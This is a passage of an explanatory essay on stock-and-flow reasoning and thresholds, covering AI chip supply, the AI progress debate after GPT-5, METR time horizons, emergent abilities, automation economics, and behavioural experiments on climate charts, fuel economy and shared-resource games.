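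The same review describes an experiment by Newell and colleagues in which people saw a total that climbed and then levelled off, and had to say how one of the flows must change to produce that pattern. The right answer was always to reduce that flow. People did better when the total was a debt and they had to cut spending than when it was savings and they had to cut earnings, although the two problems were mathematically the same. Some people may have answered correctly because debt feels bad, without understanding how it builds up.

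The failure rate therefore varies with the people tested and the wording of the question, and no single percentage describes it. But the error is common among highly educated people, and it has persisted in every format researchers have tried.

### The same jobs, shown as a total and as a change

In the store experiments, people had to convert flows into a stock. Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio removed that step in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*. They showed people the same data either as a total or as a series of changes, and asked them to interpret it.

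Their first experiment used private-sector jobs in the United States from 2007 to 2013. Half of the 100 participants saw a chart of the number of jobs each month, and half saw a chart of the monthly gain or loss. In 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, the country was losing jobs, but the losses were shrinking, so the line on the first chart falls through most of the year while the line on the second climbs towards zero.

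| | Saw total jobs | Saw monthly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Said Obama made the economy better in his first year | 24% | 66% |
| Said he made it worse | 60% | 8% |
| Average date given for the start of the recovery | June 2010 | November 2009 |

A second experiment with 200 people produced the same reversal. The choice of chart moved opinions of Obama's effect by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 1.2-point gap between self-described conservatives and liberals.

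Charts of changes do not always look more cheerful. In 2010 the country was gaining jobs at a steady rate, so the total was rising and the line for monthly changes was flat. Of the people who saw totals, 80% said the economy had improved, compared with 58% of those who saw changes. For both years, people judged by the direction of the line they saw.

People's forecasts also followed the direction of the line they saw. In a later experiment, 605 people saw invented data in which a total was still rising, but by less each year, and forecast the total one year ahead. Among those who saw a chart of the total, 96% expected it to be higher. Among those who saw a chart of the yearly changes, 15% expected the total to be higher and 61% expected it to fall. Among those who saw both charts side by side, 72% expected it to be higher.

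Part of this gap arose because many people who saw the changes seem to have mistaken them for totals. But even among people who read the figures accurately, Spiller and colleagues found that 97% of those who saw totals forecast a rise, compared with 25% of those who saw changes. People can understand the numbers and still extend whichever line they are shown. When the researchers replaced the graphs with tables, the gap narrowed to 86% against 42%.

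Spiller and colleagues rightly don't say which forecast was better. If the additions keep shrinking, they will eventually reach zero and the total will stop rising, but if they level off above zero, the total will keep rising. A forecaster can't tell which will happen from the figures alone and has to know something about what is causing the change. Much is known about the causes in the case of AI chips.

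### AI chips as a stock and a flow

Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of AI computing power by adding up the chips that manufacturers have sold. Because chips differ in performance, it converts the total into Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), the stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, and that year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is 1, then 2025 added 2, for a total of 3. The additions in 2024 were 2 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.74, so the stock at the start of that year was only about 0.26.

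What would happen in 2026 if companies stopped increasing their purchases, or even cut them?

| Additions in 2026, compared with 2025 | Amount added | Stock at the end of 2026 | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as large | 5 | 8 | 167% |
| The same | 2 | 5 | 67% |
| Half as large | 1 | 4 | 33% |

If AI chip sales halved, chip makers would suffer, because their revenue depends on how many chips they sell each year. Newspapers would reasonably call it a crash. But the world's total AI computing power would still grow by a third that year, and data centres would need more electricity to run it.

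The stock can shrink only if owners retire chips faster than they buy them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly subtract retired chips, on the grounds that most of the stock is so new that retirements hardly matter. In the units above, chips sold before 2024 account for 0.26 of the total of 3. If owners scrapped all of them in 2026 and bought half as much as in 2025, the stock would still rise from 3 to about 3.7.

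These are estimates, and Epoch AI considers most of its figures for individual chips accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. The stock also includes chips that have been sold but may not be running yet. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, and if they take six, about 12 million were. A fall in sales would therefore affect the number of running chips some months later.

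The most recent figures are easy to misread because chip sales are still growing, but more slowly than in 2023. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. There is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

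When growth in AI chip sales slows, sales are still rising, and the stock of chips increases by a larger amount each quarter. Similarly, a driver who accelerates less sharply is still speeding up and getting further from home. But a careless reader of an accurate news report that growth has slowed might think that sales have fallen, and then that there is less computing power than before.

Since 2024 the correlation heuristic has worked fairly well for AI chips, because the additions have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate. In 2025 the additions grew by a factor of 2.7 and the stock by a factor of 3. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, about what one would expect from the first row of the table. Someone who estimated the stock's growth from sales growth would have been nearly right throughout, with no warning that the method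 fails when sales level off.

The slower growth does matter for some questions. Suppose additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year and buyers then hold their purchases at the latest quarterly rate. The stock at that point equals the current yearly rate of additions divided by g, the natural logarithm of 2.5 (about 0.92), which is about 13 months of purchases. So the stock would take 13 months to double, where it had taken nine. The doubling after that would take 26 months, and the next one 52.

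Flat purchases would therefore look like a mild slowdown in the first year and a severe one by the third. A forecaster who expects AI to improve only as long as computing power keeps multiplying should take flat purchases seriously, even though the stock would still grow, but one who wants to know how many AI models the world can run next year could almost ignore them.

Spending is a different flow. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company with a fixed budget can buy more computing power every year. Epoch AI concludes that flat spending could keep increasing the stock for years, and sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if spending stops growing.

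### GPT-5 and the wall

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people were already talking about AI hitting a wall. Many users had expected a dramatic leap and found the model only moderately better than the ones they already had. Some commentators concluded that AI had stopped improving or soon would.

People confuse the gain from one release with the level the models have reached. The gain is like a flow and the level is like a stock, so a small gain means the level has risen a little, not that it is low or has stopped rising.

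Measuring progress per release is also a problem, because a flow needs a unit of time and AI companies don't release models at regular intervals. OpenAI released o3, its previous leading reasoning model, in April 2025, only four months before GPT-5. The trend METR had published that March had time horizons doubling every seven months. At that rate, the time horizon should grow by a factor of about 1.5 in the four months from o3 to GPT-5, and about 18 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

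METR's estimates at the time fitted this fairly well. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, about 1.5 times that of o3 and more than 20 times that of GPT-4. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a small step because little time had passed between the two releases. If a company releases models twice as often, each one will look half as impressive even if the year's progress is the same.

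The critics had a better argument than disappointment with one model, because a total can approach a limit when its gains shrink. If each release adds half as much as the one before (1, then ½, then ¼ and so on), the total never passes 2, however many releases there are. So people who thought the gains were shrinking had good reason to ask whether AI was nearing a ceiling. But their evidence was weak, because a single release can't establish that gains are shrinking.

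There was also a concrete reason to expect smaller gains. Much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies had started with a small amount of this training and could increase it very quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* recalls that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep up this pace for one or two more years at most before reaching the limits of their computing power. After that, the exceptional growth in capabilities might slow. This argument meets most of the standard that *The Limits to Growth* set for anyone who rejects an extrapolation, since it specifies which factor will change and roughly when.

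The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5, when most of the one or two years had passed. That month, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons doubling about twice as fast as on METR's earlier trend. Naam's doubts about benchmarks apply to this finding too, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had hit a wall in the summer of 2025.

One reason may be that the leading companies kept getting more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. In November 2026 it found that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold.

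Companies can increase their chip supply faster than the world does only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their supply each year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its yearly spending, from a base that may already be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. The critics' argument about limits may therefore have been right about the mechanism but wrong about the date, although nobody can yet be sure.

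### Where the comparison breaks down

Capability is not literally a stock, because it doesn't add up the way chips do. A million chips added to a million chips make two million. But a company doesn't make a new model by adding ability to the old one. It may train the new model from scratch, and the result can be better at programming and worse at something else. Whether capability has a measurable size at all is a separate question.

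The stock of chips must keep rising as long as more chips are added than retired. Capability has no such guarantee, but it is reasonable to expect its level to hold because a disappointing new model doesn't make the old ones worse. Companies can still withdraw an old model, however, and users who relied on it may then lose something.

Unlike the size of a chip order, the size of a gain also depends on how you measure it. From o3 to GPT-5, the time horizon rose by about 45 minutes, or a little over half a doubling. A jump from 18 to 27 hours would be a similar fraction of a doubling but would add nine hours. One reader could compare the two steps and say that progress was steady, while another could say that it was twelve times faster, and both would have the numbers right.

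## How steady improvement produces sudden changes in what AI can do

The fish in the pond were fine until day 47 because they could live with a certain amount of plant and no more. Much of the work people want from AI has a similar limit, though it is usually harder to see. A single bad step can ruin a long task. A manager may keep a job in her own department until a model's mistakes become rare, and a process may need a person until a machine can do the last remaining part. Other jumps appear only in test results because of how researchers score the models.

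### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it makes mistakes at the same rate at every step, however well it has done so far, then

success on the whole task = (1 − error rate per step)^(number of steps)

The table shows what happens as the error rate keeps halving.

| Error rate per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
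|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

The model improves steadily, but its progress looks different depending on the length of the task. On ten-step tasks, it starts out decent and gradually gets better, while on 100-step tasks it goes from almost useless to mostly successful. Someone who only has 1,000-step tasks might conclude that these are beyond the model, although halving its error rate three more times would raise its success rate on them to 73%.

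Progress before the jump is also hard to detect. When the per-step error rate falls from 8% to 4%, success on the 100-step task rises about seventyfold, from 0.024% to 1.7%. A researcher who ran the task 20 times at each error rate would probably see no successes at either.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. AI agents are models that work through tasks by themselves. Real tasks aren't divided into numbered steps, so Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. His model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. In Ord's model, an agent's 50% time horizon works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing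 two days' work.

If the failure rate halves every seven months, the time horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months, so the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But the success rate on any one task stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and then levels off.

### When models fix their own mistakes

The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the task, but a model that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 4% of steps and fixes three quarters of them. Only 1% of steps then stay wrong, so it completes the 100-step task 37% of the time instead of 2%. If it fixes 15 out of 16 mistakes, it succeeds 78% of the time. A model could therefore become useful suddenly by getting better at fixing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

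Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting when an action failed, instead of repeating it.

If agents recover from mistakes, they should do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, as people do. Ord noticed that the people METR tested completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves, or that the figures might only reflect a mix of people of different ability.

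Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success on a task = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% time horizon)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord first hypothesized. When k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong and put the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6.

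The value of k affects how sudden the change is. This table follows one eight-hour task as an agent's time horizon grows.

| 50% time horizon | Success, constant failure rate (k = 1) | Success, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 32 hours | 84% | 74% |

With the lower k, the agent starts to succeed occasionally much sooner but takes longer to become dependable. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the whole table covers a year and a half.

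The lower k may still not mean that agents recover as they go. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks, as though it became more reliable after the first hour. But its failure rate on any given task is constant. It fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't show whether agents recover, however good the data, because the failure rate within each task could be rising and the curve would look the same.

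In four experiments, Zhao also found that two open reasoning models did the same opening steps less accurately when the task asked for twice as many steps. Most of this effect seems to have come from the longer lists of material in the prompt. The effect works against error correction, but the task was artificial, so the experiments don't show how large it is in ordinary work.

Some tasks barely resemble a chain of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the example of Project Euler's math puzzles, which often depend on one correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation.

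### The emergent-abilities dispute

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in AI ability before METR measured any time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then accuracy rose sharply. The same thing happened with LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion.

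Some failures at first looked like design flaws. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one version of a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design and training might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

Wei and colleagues thought nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the scores of smaller models, which is worrying if some of the abilities are dangerous. They also noticed that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps, because many tests gave a mark only for an exactly correct answer. On six of the tasks, a smoother measure, based on the probability the model gave to the right answer, showed small models improving while the ordinary score stayed flat. They considered this explanation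 incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on tests in which the model only had to choose between given answers.

In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring was the main explanation. Suppose the answer to an addition has five digits, and a model needs all five for a mark:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
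|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The step-chain formula applies here too, with five steps. When the Stanford team gave credit for each correct digit, scores on addition problems rose gradually with model size. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

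Later research found that both sides were partly right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the debate in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and concluded that smoother measures remove some jumps but leave others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, listing studies that found sharp changes in smooth measures, in the error on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appear once a model's training error falls to a certain level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures of a model's writing changed abruptly at the same time, though only in small models.

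Models' overall error falls smoothly even though they may learn some skills abruptly. Barez and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, which is that a model learns many separate skills at different times, and each skill is needed in a different share of the training text. Similarly, each lamp in a town is either on or off, but the total light rises gradually at dusk as people come home at different times. A smooth average is therefore little evidence that any particular skill will develop gradually.

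Researchers can sometimes predict a jump by looking inside the model. In the best-known case, small models learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. They soon memorised the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones for a long time, until their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose. Researchers who examined the models found that a general method of calculating had been forming gradually throughout the flat period, so they could have predicted the jump by measuring changes inside the models. Barez and colleagues caution that the numbers from such experiments may not carry over to large language models.

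Wei and colleagues' examples and a later catalogue together include 137 claimed emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues note that for most of these, nobody has tested whether the jump in score comes with a change inside the model.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

AI models can improve at a task for years without anyone using them to do it. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons wrote in January 2026 that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are serious and hard to spot.

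A simple calculation shows where a figure like 98% could come from. Suppose a job takes an employee one hour, and an AI failure that nobody notices takes 50 hours to put right. (The price of the AI has a threshold of its own, so leave it out for now.) Delegating the job saves one hour each time but loses 50 hours each time the AI fails, so

break-even success rate = 1 − (hours saved per job ÷ hours lost per failure)

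which is 98% here. At a success rate of 60%, delegating would lose the manager 19 hours per job on average. At 90% it would lose her four hours, and at 96% one hour. She is right to keep the job with her staff at all three levels, so the model's rise from 60% to 96%, which would look impressive on a benchmark, changes nothing in her department. At 99% she saves half an hour per job and the decision flips.

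The employee's own mistakes lower the break-even rate slightly, to 96% if employees fail 2% of the time at the same cost per failure.

Checking matters far more. If a supervisor can spot any failure in ten minutes, and an employee then does the job instead, delegation is worthwhile whenever the AI succeeds more than 17% of the time. The same model on the same job might therefore need a 98% success rate in one company and 17% in another, and a faster way of checking can make a job worth delegating without any improvement in the model. This may be one reason programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes, was among the first kinds of work people gave to agents.

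AI agents could take years to go from succeeding at a task 50% of the time to the reliability a job needs. Using a constant-rate model, Ord calculated that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally estimated, agents would reach 99% on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Each further "nine" (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another two years.

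The same calculation for 98% gives about three years at the old pace and a year and a half at the pace of late 2026. If k is 0.6, the waits are about five years and two and a half years. Epoch AI made a similar point in 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Its rough extrapolation put their 99% horizon at under a minute, which helps explain why people were still doing many jobs of less than an hour themselves.

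These long waits are uncertain because the available data contain little information about very high reliability. Ord compared Hamilton's curve with METR's and found that they fit the measurements about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR's researcher estimated that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if errors in the test made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would never appear to reach 99%.

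### The last part of the job

Reliability determines when a company can hand one task to AI, but most jobs consist of many tasks. Suppose a product needs ten tasks that each take a worker an hour, and AI takes them over one at a time, doing each in negligible time.

| Tasks AI does | Human hours per product | Products per worker in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
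| 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | no longer limited by the worker's time |

Suppose a product takes ten one-hour tasks and a worker has 40 hours a week. Each task AI takes over saves one hour per product, but the effect on output grows. The first adds less than half a product a week, and the ninth adds 20. Once AI does the tenth, the worker's time no longer limits output.

Economists often study such jobs with the "O-ring" model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of its parts, so one bad part greatly lowers the quality of the whole. If nine parts are 99% good and the tenth is 50% good, the whole comes to 46%. Improving the weak part to 99% nearly doubles that, while perfecting one of the others adds less than half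 a percentage point. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when tasks are linked this way, automating one changes how much a company gains from automating the others. Companies may therefore automate several tasks at once, even though the technology improved smoothly.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps, one of which takes a person 6 minutes and the other 8 (the paper gives no units, so minutes are used here for illustration). When AI quality is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, AI succeeds at the easy step 90% of the time and at the hard one about 30%. The worker takes 4 minutes to check an attempt, and if AI does both steps in a row, she checks only the final result.

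- Below a quality of 0.5, the company uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes, so improvements in AI have no effect at all.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and the expected time falls from 14 minutes to a little over 10.
- Above 0.92, it pays to let AI do both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1.

The last 0.08 increase in quality saves more time than all the earlier improvement. Demirer and colleagues call the points at which the best arrangement changes "reorganization thresholds". They also found that the steps people already give to AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow, as their model predicts. This supports the idea that chaining matters, but it is not evidence that companies have seen such jumps in productivity yet.

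Automating the first part of a job sometimes saves no time. The economist Philip Trammell, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), imagines a programmer who spends half of her eight-hour day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code but she debugs unfamiliar code at half her usual speed, debugging takes the full eight hours. Once AI can debug as well, it saves all eight. Trammell's paper, *Workflows and Automation*, makes this argument for any group of tasks in which doing one helps a worker do the others.

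The part AI still can't do can be something nobody thinks of as a task. Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails when AI can draft them in seconds. The AI often didn't know their schedule, what they wanted, or what they had discussed with the recipient last week.

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains when this might happen. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on strategy, which makes the service better, and lower prices may bring in more clients. Partial automation can therefore raise the value of the human part. But Gans adds that once a machine can credibly do everything, the effect on wages is much harder to predict. A worker whose pay has been rising may therefore be close to a threshold without being able to tell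 from her pay alone.

A whole economy may change more smoothly than any one company, since different jobs will lose their last human task at different times. It may also take longer. The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. He thinks the risks could come sooner, because damaging a single link can break a chain.

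### Is the threshold in the world or in the score?

Some of these thresholds come from the work itself, and others come from how people choose to measure it. Researchers can tell them apart by scoring the same results under a different rule and checking whether people's decisions would still change at the same point. If the jump disappears from the chart and nobody had reason to act differently at that point, the threshold came from the measurement. If people's decisions would still change there, the threshold comes from the work, even if the new chart is smooth.

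If METR reported 80% time horizons instead of 50% ones, its figures would fall to between a quarter and a sixth of their present length, but no manager would take back a job she had delegated to AI. The 50% threshold is therefore part of how METR measures AI. A manager who requires 98% reliability before delegating a job bases that threshold on how bad a failure would be, so changing a benchmark would not affect it.

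The addition problems are less clear. Scoring each digit separately turns the jump into a gradual rise, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out. But a shop that uses the model to add up bills needs the whole total to be right, so it would find the model useless at 50% accuracy per digit and fairly good at 98%. The exact-answer score exaggerated how suddenly the model learned to add, but it showed fairly accurately when the shop could start using the model.

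For this reason, the smoother score is useful even when the threshold is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones where possible, and looking for measures inside the model that change before the visible jump. A shopkeeper who saw only the share of correct totals rise from 0.2% to 3% would learn very little. If she saw the accuracy per digit rise from 30% to 50%, she could work out how high it must be before she could rely on the totals, and start estimating when that would happen.

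## What people notice before and after a threshold

A shopkeeper who judges AI models only by whether they add up her bills correctly may think they aren't improving while the totals are wrong, then think AI has just leapt forward when the totals come out right. Both times she overlooks that a model must reach a certain level of ability before its totals are correct.

"Threshold neglect" is a convenient label for this, but it isn't an established finding. Researchers have measured exponential growth bias and stock-flow failure directly many times. The evidence on thresholds is weaker and comes from experiments on climate charts, fuel economy and shared resources that mostly set out to answer other questions. Some of it is even evidence against neglect, because people who know where a threshold lies often respond to it sensibly.

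It matters whether people in each experiment ignored the threshold, put it in the wrong place, or knew it existed and reacted to not knowing exactly where it was.

### The lake that stopped freezing

People used to skate on Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, but winters there have warmed by about 4°F since 1970, and the ice is now rarely thick enough. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton University, interviewed residents about the lake in 2020. She told Grist that they had noticed they could skate less often but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change.

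In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told people about an invented town with a tradition of skating on its lake. One randomly chosen group saw a chart of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a chart that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong.

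People who saw the lake chart rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperature chart, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. When the charts used real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Adding a trend line to the temperature chart didn't remove the difference.

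Across the main experiments, which had 799 participants, the two groups' average ratings were 0.40 standard deviations apart (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The effect is reliable but modest. The temperature group did not ignore the warming, since its average rating was well above the middle of the scale.

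The temperature group also thought the lake's freezing had changed less than the lake group thought it had. This is the closest the study comes to showing threshold neglect, because the temperature group could see the winters warming and knew that the town skated on its lake, yet inferred a smaller effect on the ice. But they had no record of the lake freezing, and a cautious guess is not obviously a mistake. A ten-point scale of "impact" also has no correct answer.

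### Why a gradual change looks sudden

The lake chart seems to have worked by making a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter averages below 0°C. The average winter temperature starts at −2°C and rises one degree every 20 years, while individual winters typically differ from that trend by about two degrees. The lake would freeze in about 15 of the first 20 winters, 12 of the next 20, then 8, then 5.

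The ice disappears gradually, and the climate didn't suddenly change in any one year. But the chart records winters of −0.1°C and −6°C both as "frozen". A reader sees mostly frozen winters on the left and mostly unfrozen ones on the right, and naturally looks for the point where one became the other.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation with computer modelling and follow-up experiments on 398 people. When asked, 73% of participants who saw the lake chart said they noticed a point at which the data shifted, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the shift. In both groups, people who noticed a shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

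The participants noticed the effect of the threshold and mistook it for a sudden change in the trend. More than half of the temperature group made the same mistake without any yes-or-no data, although the question may have suggested a sudden change to some of them.

The illusion may not explain the whole difference. The researchers accept in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a part. People may care more about a lost skating tradition than about a number of degrees. An experiment with a less emotional yes-or-no measure would help to separate the effect of emotional connection from that of the illusion.

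Before a threshold, people can miss slow change because they adjust to it. Grist describes earlier research that found people base their sense of normal weather on roughly the past two to eight years. Each winter then seems ordinary compared with the last few, however different it is from the winters of 1940. People who use AI every day might adjust in the same way, and much faster, but that is a guess by analogy.

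### Judging by the size of the step

As a car's miles per gallon rise, its fuel use falls along a curve with no threshold, and people misjudge that curve badly. The fuel a car uses is the distance divided by its miles per gallon. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that gets 12 miles per gallon with one that gets 14 saves about 120 gallons, while replacing one that gets 28 with one that gets 40 saves about 107.

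In 2008, researchers at Duke University reported asking 77 students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel they would save. Sixty per cent ranked them by the increase in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them correctly. In another experiment, a town with 100 cars of each type could upgrade one type from 15 to 19 miles per gallon or the other from 34 to 44. The first option saves more than twice as much fuel, but 75% of people chose the second. When the researchers also showed people the gallons each car used per 100 miles, 64% chose the first option.

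These people weren't dealing with a threshold, but they judged a change by its size and overlooked where on the scale it happened. People make the same mistake when they look at a trend without asking how near it is to a threshold. A good part of the error in the study came from the unit, since many people chose correctly once they had a better one.

With AI, the valuable small improvements are usually near the top of the scale. If a model's success rate on each step of a task rises from 50% to 75%, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from one to about two. If the rate rises from 98% to 99%, that number rises from 34 to 69. The second improvement looks 25 times smaller on an ordinary chart.

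### Games with a point of collapse

Economists have studied thresholds in games played for real money, in which a group loses heavily if it crosses the threshold. When people know where the threshold is, they mostly avoid crossing it. Researchers in Stockholm gave small groups a shared stock of 50 units that grew back as the players harvested it. For half of the groups, growth fell from seven units a period to one if the stock dropped below 20. Those groups communicated more effectively, overharvested less and earned more. In theory, the threshold should have made no difference to groups that cooperated, because the best strategy kept the stock well above it. But even the cooperative groups, whose main fault was harvesting too little, managed the stock better when there was a threshold.

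Groups do much worse when they don't know where the threshold is. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022) had 318 students play in groups of six. Each player claimed tokens from a shared account, and if the group claimed more than the limit, everyone got nothing for that round. Some groups knew that the limit was 100, while others knew only that it would be 50, 100 or 150.

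When groups couldn't talk, those that knew the limit exceeded it 23% of the time. Groups that knew only that the limit was one of three equally likely values claimed more than 100 tokens 73% of the time. Groups that knew the three values but not their odds did so 64% of the time.

Taking more was often in a player's own interest, even though it looks reckless. Suppose the other five players claim 83 tokens between them. A player who claims 17 brings the total to 100 and has a two-in-three chance of keeping her tokens, which is worth about 11 tokens on average. If she claims 67 instead, the total is 150 and she has a one-in-three chance of keeping them, which is worth about 22. She knows there is a limit, but not knowing where it is makes the gamble profitable for her, and the rest of the group bears most of the risk.

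People also sometimes misjudge where a limit is. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) cites earlier experiments in which people who were less sure how large a shared resource was tended to overestimate it, and so to take too much. One suggested reason is that people treat a wide range of possible sizes as a sign of a large average size, and another is optimism. Overestimating the limit could also explain the claims in the 2022 game, so we can't tell from the game how much of the extra harvesting came from that error and how much from gambling.

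### A threshold that moves by five chips

The clearest evidence that people respond to uncertainty comes from Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and everyone in the group received €0.05 for each chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, but some groups knew it exactly and others knew only a range.

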